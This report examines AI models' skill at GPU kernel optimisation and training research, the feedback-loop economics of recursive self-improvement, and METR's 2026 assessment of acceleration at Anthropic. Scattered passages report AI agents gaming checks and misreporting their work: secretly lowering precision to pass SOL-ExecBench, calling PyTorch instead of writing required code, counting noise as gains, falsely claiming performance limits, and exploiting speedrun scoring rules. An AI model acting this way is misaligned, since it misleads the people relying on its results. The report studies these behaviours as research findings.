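Lasting growth from this source would require the bound to move faster. Suppose models helped engineers design chips that improved by 2.2x per generation instead of 2x. After one generation the advantage would be only 1.10x, less than the 1.13x from faster tuning. After two it would be 1.21x, and after five it would be 1.61x and still growing. Even a slightly faster rate of chip improvement would therefore eventually yield a larger gain than perfect kernels.

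SOLAR can calculate what a chip would need to run a given model at a given speed. Huang and colleagues did this for pi0, a robot-control model with 3 billion weights, with a target of 500 runs a second. On Jetson Thor, even perfect fused code could run it only 78 times a second. To reach the target, the chip would need 6.4 times its memory bandwidth but only 1.9 times its arithmetic speed. A larger robot model would need 19.7 times the bandwidth and 8.3 times the arithmetic speed, and Huang and colleagues concluded that its developers would have to change the model as well as the chip.

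There is little public evidence that language models have improved chips in this way. Google hasn't published how much faster or cheaper AlphaEvolve has made its TPUs, and its ordinary design software also found the one circuit change Google described in detail. New chips also take years to design and manufacture, so better chips would reach developers much more slowly than a new kernel would.

Changing the computation is quicker. In one form of attention that DeepSeek uses, the model multiplies four matrices, and the order in which it does the multiplications doesn't change the result. Huang and colleagues found that working from left to right takes 2.04 times as many operations as the best order. Using the best order lowers the minimum time the arithmetic takes on every chip, and a model can do this kind of search in minutes.

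Lowering precision also moves the bound, and it was the most common way that agents cheated on SOL-ExecBench. In 6.4% of submissions, they did the arithmetic in a less precise format and converted the result back to pass the test, which broke the benchmark's rule requiring 32-bit arithmetic. A developer could use the same method to serve a model more cheaply after checking that its answers were still good enough.

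A model could go further and choose an architecture because it suits the chip. A design that moves half as many bytes per generated token would halve the bound for memory-limited generation, but researchers would have to train and test it to find out whether it was as capable as the old one, which takes far longer than timing a kernel. Edward Lin and colleagues argue that kernels and hardware already influence each other, since chip designers add features for the operations that new models need and engineers then write faster kernels to use them. Models that can quickly write kernels for an untried architecture or a proposed chip would speed up this process, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

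## Why kernel optimization is easier to automate than other AI research

Timing a new kernel takes seconds, while finding out whether a new architecture makes a model more capable takes a training run. This difference explains much of why models became good at kernels so early. It also limits how much their success with kernels implies about the rest of AI research, where results are slower, noisier and harder to score.

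### What makes a task easy to automate

Software can run most of an improvement cycle without a person if the task has five properties:

- a single number to improve, so that software can rank the candidates
- fast, cheap trials, so that a model can afford to fail hundreds of times
- a reference output, which shows whether a candidate still does its job
- low noise, so that a better score usually means a better candidate
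- separable pieces, so that a gain in one part survives changes elsewhere

METR (2026) lists a well-defined metric, regular progress and cheap verification among its criteria for a good test of agents' optimization ability. Kernel work meets all of these, and other parts of AI development meet fewer:

| | Kernels | Load balancing | Training methods | Research direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | Running time | Throughput within a response-time limit | Capability for a given amount of compute, usually through a proxy | None that people agree on |
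| Fast, cheap trials | Seconds | Quick in a simulator, slow on live traffic | Minutes for a tiny model, weeks for a large one | Months or years |
| Reference output | Yes | Hardly needed, since the answers don't change | No | No |
| Low noise | Yes | Depends on the traffic | Small gains need many repeated runs | Each choice has only one outcome |
| Separable pieces | Mostly | Partly | Often not | No |

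#### Kernels and load balancing

Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Equip*, timed the same attention kernels repeatedly, and the measured speedups typically varied by 1% and never by more than 6%. A kernel is also easy to isolate from everything around it. In the workflow that *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes, agents may change only the kernel, while the test software, data and reference versions stay fixed.

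Load balancing is nearly as easy to automate as kernel optimization. A bad rule for choosing which machine handles a request can slow the work but can't make the result wrong. Engineers can also compare rules by replaying recorded traffic, as Google did in a simulator before it changed its data-centre scheduling. But an operator has to decide how much delay to accept for higher throughput, and future traffic may not resemble the recording.

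#### Training methods

Small speedups take longer to detect when each trial is long, because noisy measurements have to be repeated. Suppose running times have a standard deviation of 1%. To distinguish a speedup of size d from this noise at two standard errors, an engineer needs about 8 × (1% ÷ d)² runs of each version. A 1% speedup takes 8 runs of each, and a 0.1% speedup takes 800. For a kernel test that lasts a second, 1,600 runs take 27 minutes. For a small language model that trains in 86 seconds, they take 38 hours on the whole machine. Nobody repeats a frontier training run even the eight times needed to detect a 1% speedup.

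Slow trials also limit how much a faster agent would help. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that researched network architectures for about ten weeks. Waiting for chips and training took roughly 90% of that time, so an agent that thought instantly would have finished only about 1.1 times as fast.

The score itself can also be disputed. *RSI Arena* (2026) gave ten agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to train a model, then compared the models on benchmarks and in human ratings. Agents that used more compute did not produce better models by either measure. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two that took about 1,000 GPU-hours each. Ten agents are too few to establish a trend, but a kernel search with fifty times as many trials should normally do better.

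#### Research direction

Unlike a kernel, a choice of research direction can't be timed, so any test of it depends on someone's judgement. *rTaste* (2026) tests agents' early-stage research judgement by having them propose small experiments, which other agents carry out and auditors assess. The median experiment takes 12 minutes to implement, but the verdict depends partly on which agent implements it. The auditors found 18% of the experiments implemented by Claude Opus 5.5 to be unsound, compared with 3% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Even a sound and original experiment may open a direction that leads nowhere, which could take years to discover.

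### Where models still struggle with kernels

Even kernel work is harder to automate than these properties suggest. Software can check and time a kernel, but it can't invent a better design, and a kernel that scores well in testing may not work well in production.

#### Production workloads

In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba tested this with a benchmark built from the company's serving traffic. They recorded which kernels ran on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators and chose 30 operators with 440 input shapes. They scored each kernel as its hardware bound divided by its running time, and weighted the operators by their share of chip time. Attention accounted for 36% of the weight, and the top five operators for about 64%.

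The best of six agents, running on GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the bound. None beat the kernels Alibaba already used, although Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.99x their speed on a typical operator. Opus reached 21% of the bound on memory-bound kernels but only 0.9% on compute-bound ones, which include the operators that use the most chip time.

Many kernels also passed without doing what the test asked. Kimi K2.6 got 23 operators fully correct, but only 10 did most of their computation in the required language. For the others, it often got the right output by calling PyTorch or the chip vendor's kernels. Comparing outputs with a reference checks whether they are correct, but not whether the model wrote the code that produced them.

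Yang and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by running it mainly on a non-Nvidia accelerator, in FlyDSL, a language the models had hardly seen in training. The low scores are therefore better evidence of how models perform on unfamiliar chips than of how they perform on Nvidia's, where they have far more examples to learn from.

They also built an agent with access to 298 reference kernels and 244 documents of optimization advice. In a small controlled study, it raised one model's score from 0.28 to 0.42, and its kernels beat the production versions on both attention operators. Much of what the models lacked was therefore expert knowledge that can be written down.

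Kernels are not fully separable from the systems that run them. According to *FastKernels* (2026), kernels that do well in isolated benchmarks routinely perform worse inside vLLM and SGLang. These systems pass data in ways the benchmarks leave out, use different compilers, and can reveal errors that appear only when the whole model runs.

#### Finding the design and writing the code

Optimizing a kernel involves finding a good design and then implementing it. *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving models the same 26 tasks with and without an explanation of the experts' design. The explanation covered the algorithm, data movement and low-level techniques, but not the experts' code or settings.

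One task comes from Muon, an algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. The kernel puts a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers through five rounds of multiplication. Straightforward code multiplies with this wide matrix ten times. The experts' design uses it only four times, works mostly on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, and gives the same result in exact arithmetic. A programmer could spend weeks tuning the straightforward version without finding this design.

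The scores below are speedups over the first correct kernel that Claude Fable 5 wrote, and a failed task counts as 0.5. The experts' kernels scored 2.33.

| Model | Without the design | With the design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Opus 4.8 nearly matched the experts once it had their design, so its main weakness was finding designs. The two open-weight models improved much less, which suggests they also had trouble writing the code. GPT-6 Astra beat the experts by a factor of 1.15 without any guidance. The comparison may favour the models a little, because they could tune their kernels to the inputs Li and colleagues timed, while the expert kernels came from libraries that have to handle many other inputs. But if the result holds, the newest model can also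 find good designs for this kind of kernel.

#### Agents with and without a person

Oliaro and colleagues compared two agents trying to match FlashAttention-3, an expert-written attention kernel for the H100's generation of chips. One worked alone, with profiler summaries, documentation, hints from expert libraries and a memory of earlier lessons. After 133 steps and $660 of model use, its best kernel ran at about half the speed of FlashAttention-3. Its last 98 steps produced no gains beyond noise, and it counted its final change as an improvement because one of 54 timings of identical code happened to be fast. It also saved to its memory a hardware limit that FlashAttention-3 doesn't run into, and in later sessions it accepted that limit as real.

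The other agent had ordinary programming tools and occasional messages from a person, who wrote no kernel code and mostly asked for measurements. It reached 1.13x the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same 26 configurations. When the person asked which configurations were lowering the average, the agent found that several were still using slow fallback code. Removing the fallback raised the average from 0.44x to 0.96x in four hours. Later the agent claimed to have reached a performance limit, but another question led it to a delay outside the kernel that it had never measured.

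Each agent was run once, and the successful agent had already spent two days on a related kernel. Oliaro and colleagues acknowledge that the person used systems expertise to decide what to ask. They have condensed those questions into a list that an agent can ask itself, but haven't tested whether the list can replace the person.

They also cite a larger comparison by a team at Baidu, *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The team entered a contest to speed up five kernels from the FlashInfer library. People chose the reference code, set the rules for accepting a kernel, and redirected the agents when they got stuck. The resulting kernels were 1.35 to 13.25 times as fast as those from a fully autonomous system, which was slower than FlashInfer on two of the five. The autonomous system was a different program, so the gap doesn't reflect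 only the effect of human help.

Both teams used models that GPT-6 Astra has since overtaken. The Cursor and Nvidia agents also beat a FlashInfer attention kernel without help from developers. Kernel work may therefore need human help only temporarily, or a large enough search may be able to replace it. For now, a person helps mainly by refusing to accept the agent's explanation of why the kernel can't go any faster.

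### What people and agents add to a training speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight H100s in the shortest time. Entries are scored on training time alone, each trial lasts minutes, and there is no reference output to match. The contest is therefore a simplified form of training-method research, though faster kernels can also improve the result.

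#### Where the records came from

METR classified the 77 training-speed records that contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31x speedup. Early records mostly changed the model's architecture. Later ones changed attention and how the work was spread across GPUs, and the most recent have more often improved the optimizer and the kernels. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by Gundlach, has a separate breakdown that also gives architecture the largest role.

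METR also rated how original each record was. It called a change shallow if someone adopted a library or tuned a setting, moderate if the change needed expert adaptation, and deep if the idea was new or came from an unexpected field. A breakthrough was an invention that others widely adopted, such as Muon, which began in the speedrun and later helped train Kimi K2.

Four records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and two of those were kernel improvements. One of the agents, Aster, cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting how several kernels load data, according to *Aster* (2026). METR rated all four records shallow or moderate in depth, and separately found that each imported or adapted an existing idea. It cautioned that four records are too few to conclude that agents have fewer deep ideas, and that a random sample of recent human records looks similar. Nobody outside the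 teams knows how many attempts failed or how much the people steered the agents.

#### What a 1% speedup costs

In METR's July 2026 study comparing costs, two leading contributors reported spending about 140 hours on six records that together gained 9.8%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. A language model's estimates for every record broadly agreed with their figures. METR estimated that each 1% speedup took 16 hours of work, or about $2,500. The estimate is very uncertain and excludes upstream research.

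METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve a record from March 2026. It reran the results many times to remove noise and found that Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had gained nothing. If both successful models used the full budget, each percent cost roughly $6,700 with Opus 4.8 and $10,000 with GPT-5.5, compared with $2,500 for people.

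Agents were better value than people at first because they found the easy gains quickly and then stalled. METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which a person would have achieved the same gain for the same money, and put it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1% speedup cost people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $14,400. Experiments made up 70–90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its own set-up wasted some of that money.

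The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some ideas exploited the scoring rules, for example by stopping training as soon as the model reached the target. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which it found by timing each step. Of GPT-5.5's changes, this is the most similar to kernel optimization, and it would also help with other models.

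#### Newer models

METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A later experiment tested all three on a version of the contest that excludes kernel work. Contestants are scored on how many training steps they need to reach the target, and they may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some settings. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models for this experiment, reported in *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. They started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 8%.

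Models are improving quickly at training-method research when the task comes with a score, though the search can be expensive. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours on about 10,000 runs over two weeks. The better one reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record at the time. At $2 per GPU-hour, the chip time would cost $28,000, or $14,000 for each 1% reduction in steps, although the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

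### Kernel work inside a research organization

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes in unusual detail which work researchers hand to agents. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organization. OpenAI says it now has an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

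The agents still needed a good deal of help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only those with a clear outcome. The excluded tasks are probably harder for agents, so this sample may overstate their abilities.

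OpenAI also sorted its agents' output with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Kernel work falls mostly under building and running. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, agents were also doing much more technical support and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens they wrote.

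This is weaker evidence about ability than it looks, because a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out. Planning's share would be small even if agents did all of it. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

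### From fast kernels to automated research

The evidence for superhuman performance on narrow engineering tasks is now good. Models have beaten expert kernels on D2K-Bench, and Anthropic's best result on its training-code test is many times what it expects of a skilled person in a day. People who infer from this that models will soon be able to do AI research argue roughly as follows:

1. Models outperform experts at optimization when they have a score.
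2. Most progress in AI comes from many small optimizations.
3. Researchers can give most of the remaining work a score.

METR's speedrun data seem to support the second step. Shallow and moderate records account for about 21x of the 31x speedup, or 89% on a logarithmic scale. If models can find such changes on their own, they could produce most of this kind of progress without deep ideas.

But a speedrun record can be simple because others have already done the hard work. One contributor gained 30% by switching to FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that other engineers had spent a long time building. Ideas imported from papers and libraries account for 6.7x of the speedup, more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. An agent that is good at finding and applying ideas would run short of them if nobody produced new ones.

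The third step is the weakest. METR notes that many parts of AI development don't amount to maximizing an existing metric, including deciding which problem deserves a metric. Supporters can reply that researchers already use proxies, such as testing an idea on a small model before spending millions of dollars on a large one. Agents could run thousands of these tests, and Prime Intellect's results suggest they would do it well.

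Small-scale tests can undervalue the ideas that matter most. METR cites research finding that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. In experiments Epoch AI describes, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew about fourfold as the scale increased, so an agent that ranked ideas by their results on the smallest models would have badly underrated it. A kernel search rarely faces this problem, because it can time the kernel on the chip and input sizes the developer will use.

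## Whether the feedback loop compounds

When a model writes a faster kernel, the gain compounds only if it helps produce a model that is better at writing kernels, or at AI research more broadly, and that finds further gains. Not everything that companies call recursive self-improvement meets this condition. METR (2026) observes that some people use the term for any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for AI that needs no human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

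### Faster systems and better successors

*Sol-H3* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) describes an Nvidia project whose "Recursive Self-Improvement loop" doesn't improve the model doing the work. (The project is unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.) The loop speeds up MiniMax-H3, an open model with 33 billion weights that generates video with sound. It profiles the software, tries fusing kernels or rearranging data in memory, times each change and compares the results with the original's. It isn't allowed to change the "generation contract", which includes the number of steps the model takes to turn noise into a video. Otherwise, an agent could drop steps and report a large speedup for a different computation.

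Most of the project's speedup came from changes the loop wasn't allowed to make. On one of Nvidia's GB200 processors, the finished system generated a five-second video in 9.5 seconds instead of 130, a 13.7x speedup. But it used 4 steps instead of the original 49, which could account for a speedup of up to 12.25x. The loop's own gains were smaller. One fusion it produced cut total time by 2.6%, with byte-identical output in tests. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that automated search suits problems with checkable answers, while open-ended design still needs people.

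Nvidia could repeat this search indefinitely without any compounding. A faster MiniMax-H3 generates videos sooner, but it doesn't write kernels, so every round starts with the same kernel writer.

GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote kernels in OpenAI's serving stack, and it runs on those kernels. The same chips can now run more copies of Sol, and OpenAI can assign some of those copies to further kernel work. But each copy is no more capable than before, so the extra copies will mostly find the same kinds of improvement sooner.

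Google's 1% cut in Gemini's training time comes closer to improving a successor. Google can use the saved chip time to train a slightly larger model or test more ideas, and a later version of AlphaEvolve can run on the resulting Gemini model. A more capable model might find designs that the old one would not have found, however many copies of it ran.

### Loop gain

Loop gain is the fraction of one round's improvement that reappears as further improvement in the next round. The fraction applies to logarithms, because speedups multiply. Suppose the first round raises effective compute by 1.25x and the loop gain is 0.5. The second round then gives the square root of 1.25, or 1.12x, the third gives 1.06x, and the gains keep shrinking. Together they approach 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56x but never exceed it. For a first gain of s and a loop gain of g below 1:

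total gain = s^(1 ÷ (1 − g))

This is how a first gain of 1.25x grows at different loop gains:

| Loop gain | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.40x | 1.48x | 1.54x | 1.56x |
| 0.8 | 1.49x | 1.72x | 2.12x | 3.05x |
| 1 | 1.56x | 1.95x | 3.05x | None |
| 1.2 | 1.63x | 2.25x | 5.26x | None |

The last two rows have no limit in the formula, but a real system has one. If every round only produced faster code for the same computations, a system at 40% of its hardware bound could speed up by at most 2.5x. It would reach that limit in the fifth round at a loop gain of 1 and in the eighth at 0.8. In practice the loop gain would start falling earlier, because each round would leave less room for improvement.

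Loop gain doesn't measure how long a round takes. At a gain of 0.8, twelve rounds give 2.8x out of a possible 3.05x. Those twelve rounds take one year if each lasts a month, but 24 years if each lasts two years. Rounds may be getting shorter. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three successive internal models between July and October 2026.

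A loop gain below 1 can still speed up growth a great deal if improvements keep arriving from outside the loop. Suppose new hardware or human research multiplies effective compute by 1.25 in every round. With a loop gain of 0.5, each of these improvements eventually becomes 1.56x, so growth settles at 1.56x per round instead of 1.25x. The loop doubles the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, but growth would fade if the outside improvements stopped.

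### The standard growth model

To estimate the loop gain, researchers need a model of how research effort turns into better software. The usual one comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is the research effort that goes into raising it:

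improvement in A per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up research. It is below 1 if doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, for example because teams duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder further improvements become as the easy ones run out.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of A, R^λ ÷ A^β. If β is positive, this rate falls as A rises, unless R rises too. When R grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ ÷ β times that of R. The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns parameter, the number of times algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once.

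Cunningham and colleagues put the returns parameter at about 1, because they take algorithmic efficiency to have grown 3x a year and estimate that research staff and experiment compute also grew about 3x a year. The estimate is rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research spending.

Without help from AI, progress in this model accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier. Studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors find that each improvement makes the next one harder. Cunningham and colleagues report the same finding in studies of past software progress, including a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI and a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought.

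Eth and Davidson ask whether automating AI research would change this. In the simplest case, AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the same chips. R then doubles whenever A does, so the loop gain equals the returns parameter. Above 1, progress accelerates with no additional chips or people, and below 1 it slows down. An estimate of about 1 therefore gives little indication of which would happen.

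#### A loop gain from current data

AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues split the loop gain into three factors that they multiply together:

- the returns parameter
- the increase in research effort for each extra point of AI capability
- the capability points gained when effective compute rises

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmark scores into one measure of capability. Doubling effective compute has added about 4.5 points to this score. With a returns parameter of 1, the loop gain reaches 1 if each additional point raises research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop gain to reach 1, adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

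Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops seem to be getting stronger but are "not currently strong enough" to keep progress accelerating without growth in outside inputs.

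These figures imply a loop gain of about 0.56. For example, suppose better kernels make training 1.25x as fast and the developer uses the speedup for a larger run. The new model scores about 1.45 points higher, which raises research effort by 13%. With a returns parameter of 1, algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by 13% too. As each improvement leads to the next, the total approaches 1.67x, about a third more than the original 1.25x.

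The 9% is probably too high for that period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because staff time is only one input to research. It is also an average over more than a year in which models changed from autocomplete tools into agents, so the latest models may add much more than 9% per point. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and two METR researchers say in the note that they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration.

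#### More copies or better ones

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort, which makes it possible to compare faster serving with a better model. They treat AI labour as the number of copies a developer can run, multiplied by a quality factor that rises with capability. An older study of the trade-off between copies and quality implies that one ECI point is worth 16% to 35% more copies. A 1.25x improvement in serving allows 1.25 times as many copies on the same chips, so it is equivalent to raising the model's score by 0.7 to 1.5 points. The larger training run in the example above gains about as much.

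In this version, the effect on research also depends on the share of the developer's research budget that goes to running AI researchers. If the share is 10%, running 1.25 times as many copies raises research effort by only 2%. At the upper end of the estimates, the loop gain would reach 1 only if AI researchers accounted for about half of research spending, and at the lower end it would fall just short of 1 even at 100%. There is no public data on the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think spending on AI researchers is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments.

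### Where systems efficiency enters

In the model, faster kernels can let a developer scale up the final training run, do more experiments on the same chips, and run more copies of AI researchers. In each case they have the same effect as buying more chips, except that the hardware bound limits the gain.

Cunningham and colleagues use kernels as their example of limited room for improvement. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two, whereas other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude. They expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt" that looks like a lasting acceleration until the easy improvements run out.

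Their second reason for expecting a spurt is a form of Amdahl's law. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. If that part becomes ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.82 times as efficient, and the improved part now takes only 9% of the compute. Its contribution to the loop gain falls in the same proportion, so a loop gain of 1.2 that depended entirely on this part would drop to about 0.2, even if the AI were still as good at improving it.

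The hardware bound limits how much kernel optimization can contribute directly, but it doesn't necessarily stop the loop. The compute that faster kernels save can go to research into training methods, which have no comparable limit. At a loop gain of 0.56, a developer that started at 40% of the hardware bound and closed the whole gap would gain 2.5x directly and a further factor of 3.3 from later rounds, about 8x in all. This is a generous upper estimate, since no developer reaches the bound everywhere. The gain would also happen only once, unless new chips or designs reopened the gap.

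Whether kernel gains compound therefore depends on the rest of the loop. If the loop gain is high, even a modest kernel speedup has large consequences, but if it is low, even perfect kernels have little lasting effect.

### What developers do with the freed chips

A kernel speedup feeds back into AI development only if the developer uses the freed chips for research, whether for experiments, agents that help run experiments, or a larger training run. Using the chips to serve more users doesn't directly improve the next model.

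Suppose a developer uses half of its chips for serving and half for research. A 20% cut in serving costs, the size that OpenAI reported, frees 10% of all its chips. If they all go to research, research compute grows 1.2x, from 50% to 60% of the total. If staff and compute contribute equally to research, research effort rises by a factor of the square root of 1.2, or about 1.10. If cheaper serving attracts more users or encourages longer answers, research may get no extra chips.

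Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other training. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. A 1.25x speedup that helped only the final run would free 2% of research compute, while one that also covered all the experiments would free 20%. Experiments may also gain more from cheap automated tuning, because they often use unusual designs for which nobody has tuned kernels.

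Running AI agents that do research is also a growing use of chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart posted by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. If that spending is proportional to serving costs, cutting those costs by 20% would let the same $600 buy 25% more work from agents. Faster serving kernels would then speed up research even if the developer never used the savings to train a larger model.

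#### The slower loop through revenue

Serving more users can still help build the next AI model, because the revenue pays for more compute and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model, in which more capable AI raises a company's revenue. The strengths of the loops add up, so the total could exceed 1 even if the loop through research alone stays at 0.56.

They expect the economic loop to be slower, which is partly why they leave it out of their calibration. Their account suggests that revenue isn't yet the main constraint, because investors provide much of the money AI companies spend. New chips also need buildings and power, and Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A new serving kernel, by contrast, works on chips the developer already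 has.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection to a runaway software loop is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. If AI produced 100 times as many ideas but the number of chips stayed the same, most of the ideas would have to wait to be tested. Loop gain would fall as AI labour became abundant, even if models kept improving.

How much it would fall depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. In a model where the two contribute equally and can partly replace each other, ten times as much labour gives √10, or 3.2 times, the research effort. If every idea needs a fixed amount of compute, ten times the labour adds nothing once the chips are fully used. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the real relationship from changes in the relative cost of staff and compute, but according to Cunningham and colleagues their results were inconclusive.

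This objection applies only partly to kernel work, because faster kernels speed up the experiments themselves. In the model with partial substitution, kernels that make every experiment 1.25 times as fast multiply research effort by 1.12. If compute is a strict bottleneck, they multiply it by the full 1.25. The scarcer compute is, the more a kernel speedup is worth compared with other uses of AI labour. But under a strict bottleneck, more AI labour can't increase the number of experiments once kernels reach their maximum speed.

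Another reply to the objection is that better judgement could make each experiment more useful, because AI researchers with good taste would run fewer that fail. In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of cases, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human's choice had led to a detour, so the test doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall. It does suggest that models are starting to help avoid unproductive experiments as well as propose new ones.

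#### Algorithms that need larger runs

Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which a better algorithm doesn't help until training runs are large enough to exploit it. In that case, capability would level off if developers stopped enlarging their training runs, no matter how many algorithms AI discovered.

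Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that developers have been making their training runs larger every year, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale and little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit the existing scale, but past data can't show how well that would work. Faster training kernels would also relieve this bottleneck, up to the hardware bound, because they would let developers do larger runs on the same budget.

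### Measured acceleration

Until late 2026, the evidence was mostly about how much AI sped up individual people's work. In July, Anthropic concluded that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. It repeated in an August risk report that its models had not reached that threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI's help with research rather than, for example, faster growth in compute. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

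#### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was the first detailed outside measurement. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

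The main public number comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the Indian Express. METR's overall range, which allows for other uncertainties, is 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7x acceleration in the Haiku 5.5 system card. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

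METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think they could account for how long it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Staff told METR that most research still advances through people working with AI, not AI working alone.

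METR agreed in its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, contrary to the company's August judgement.

#### How far to trust it

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the attribution to AI. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and acknowledged that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the data.

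The index also covers tasks that software can easily check, which may be the ones where AI research helps most, so it could exaggerate the improvement in other abilities. Infobae notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the comparison look more dramatic. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

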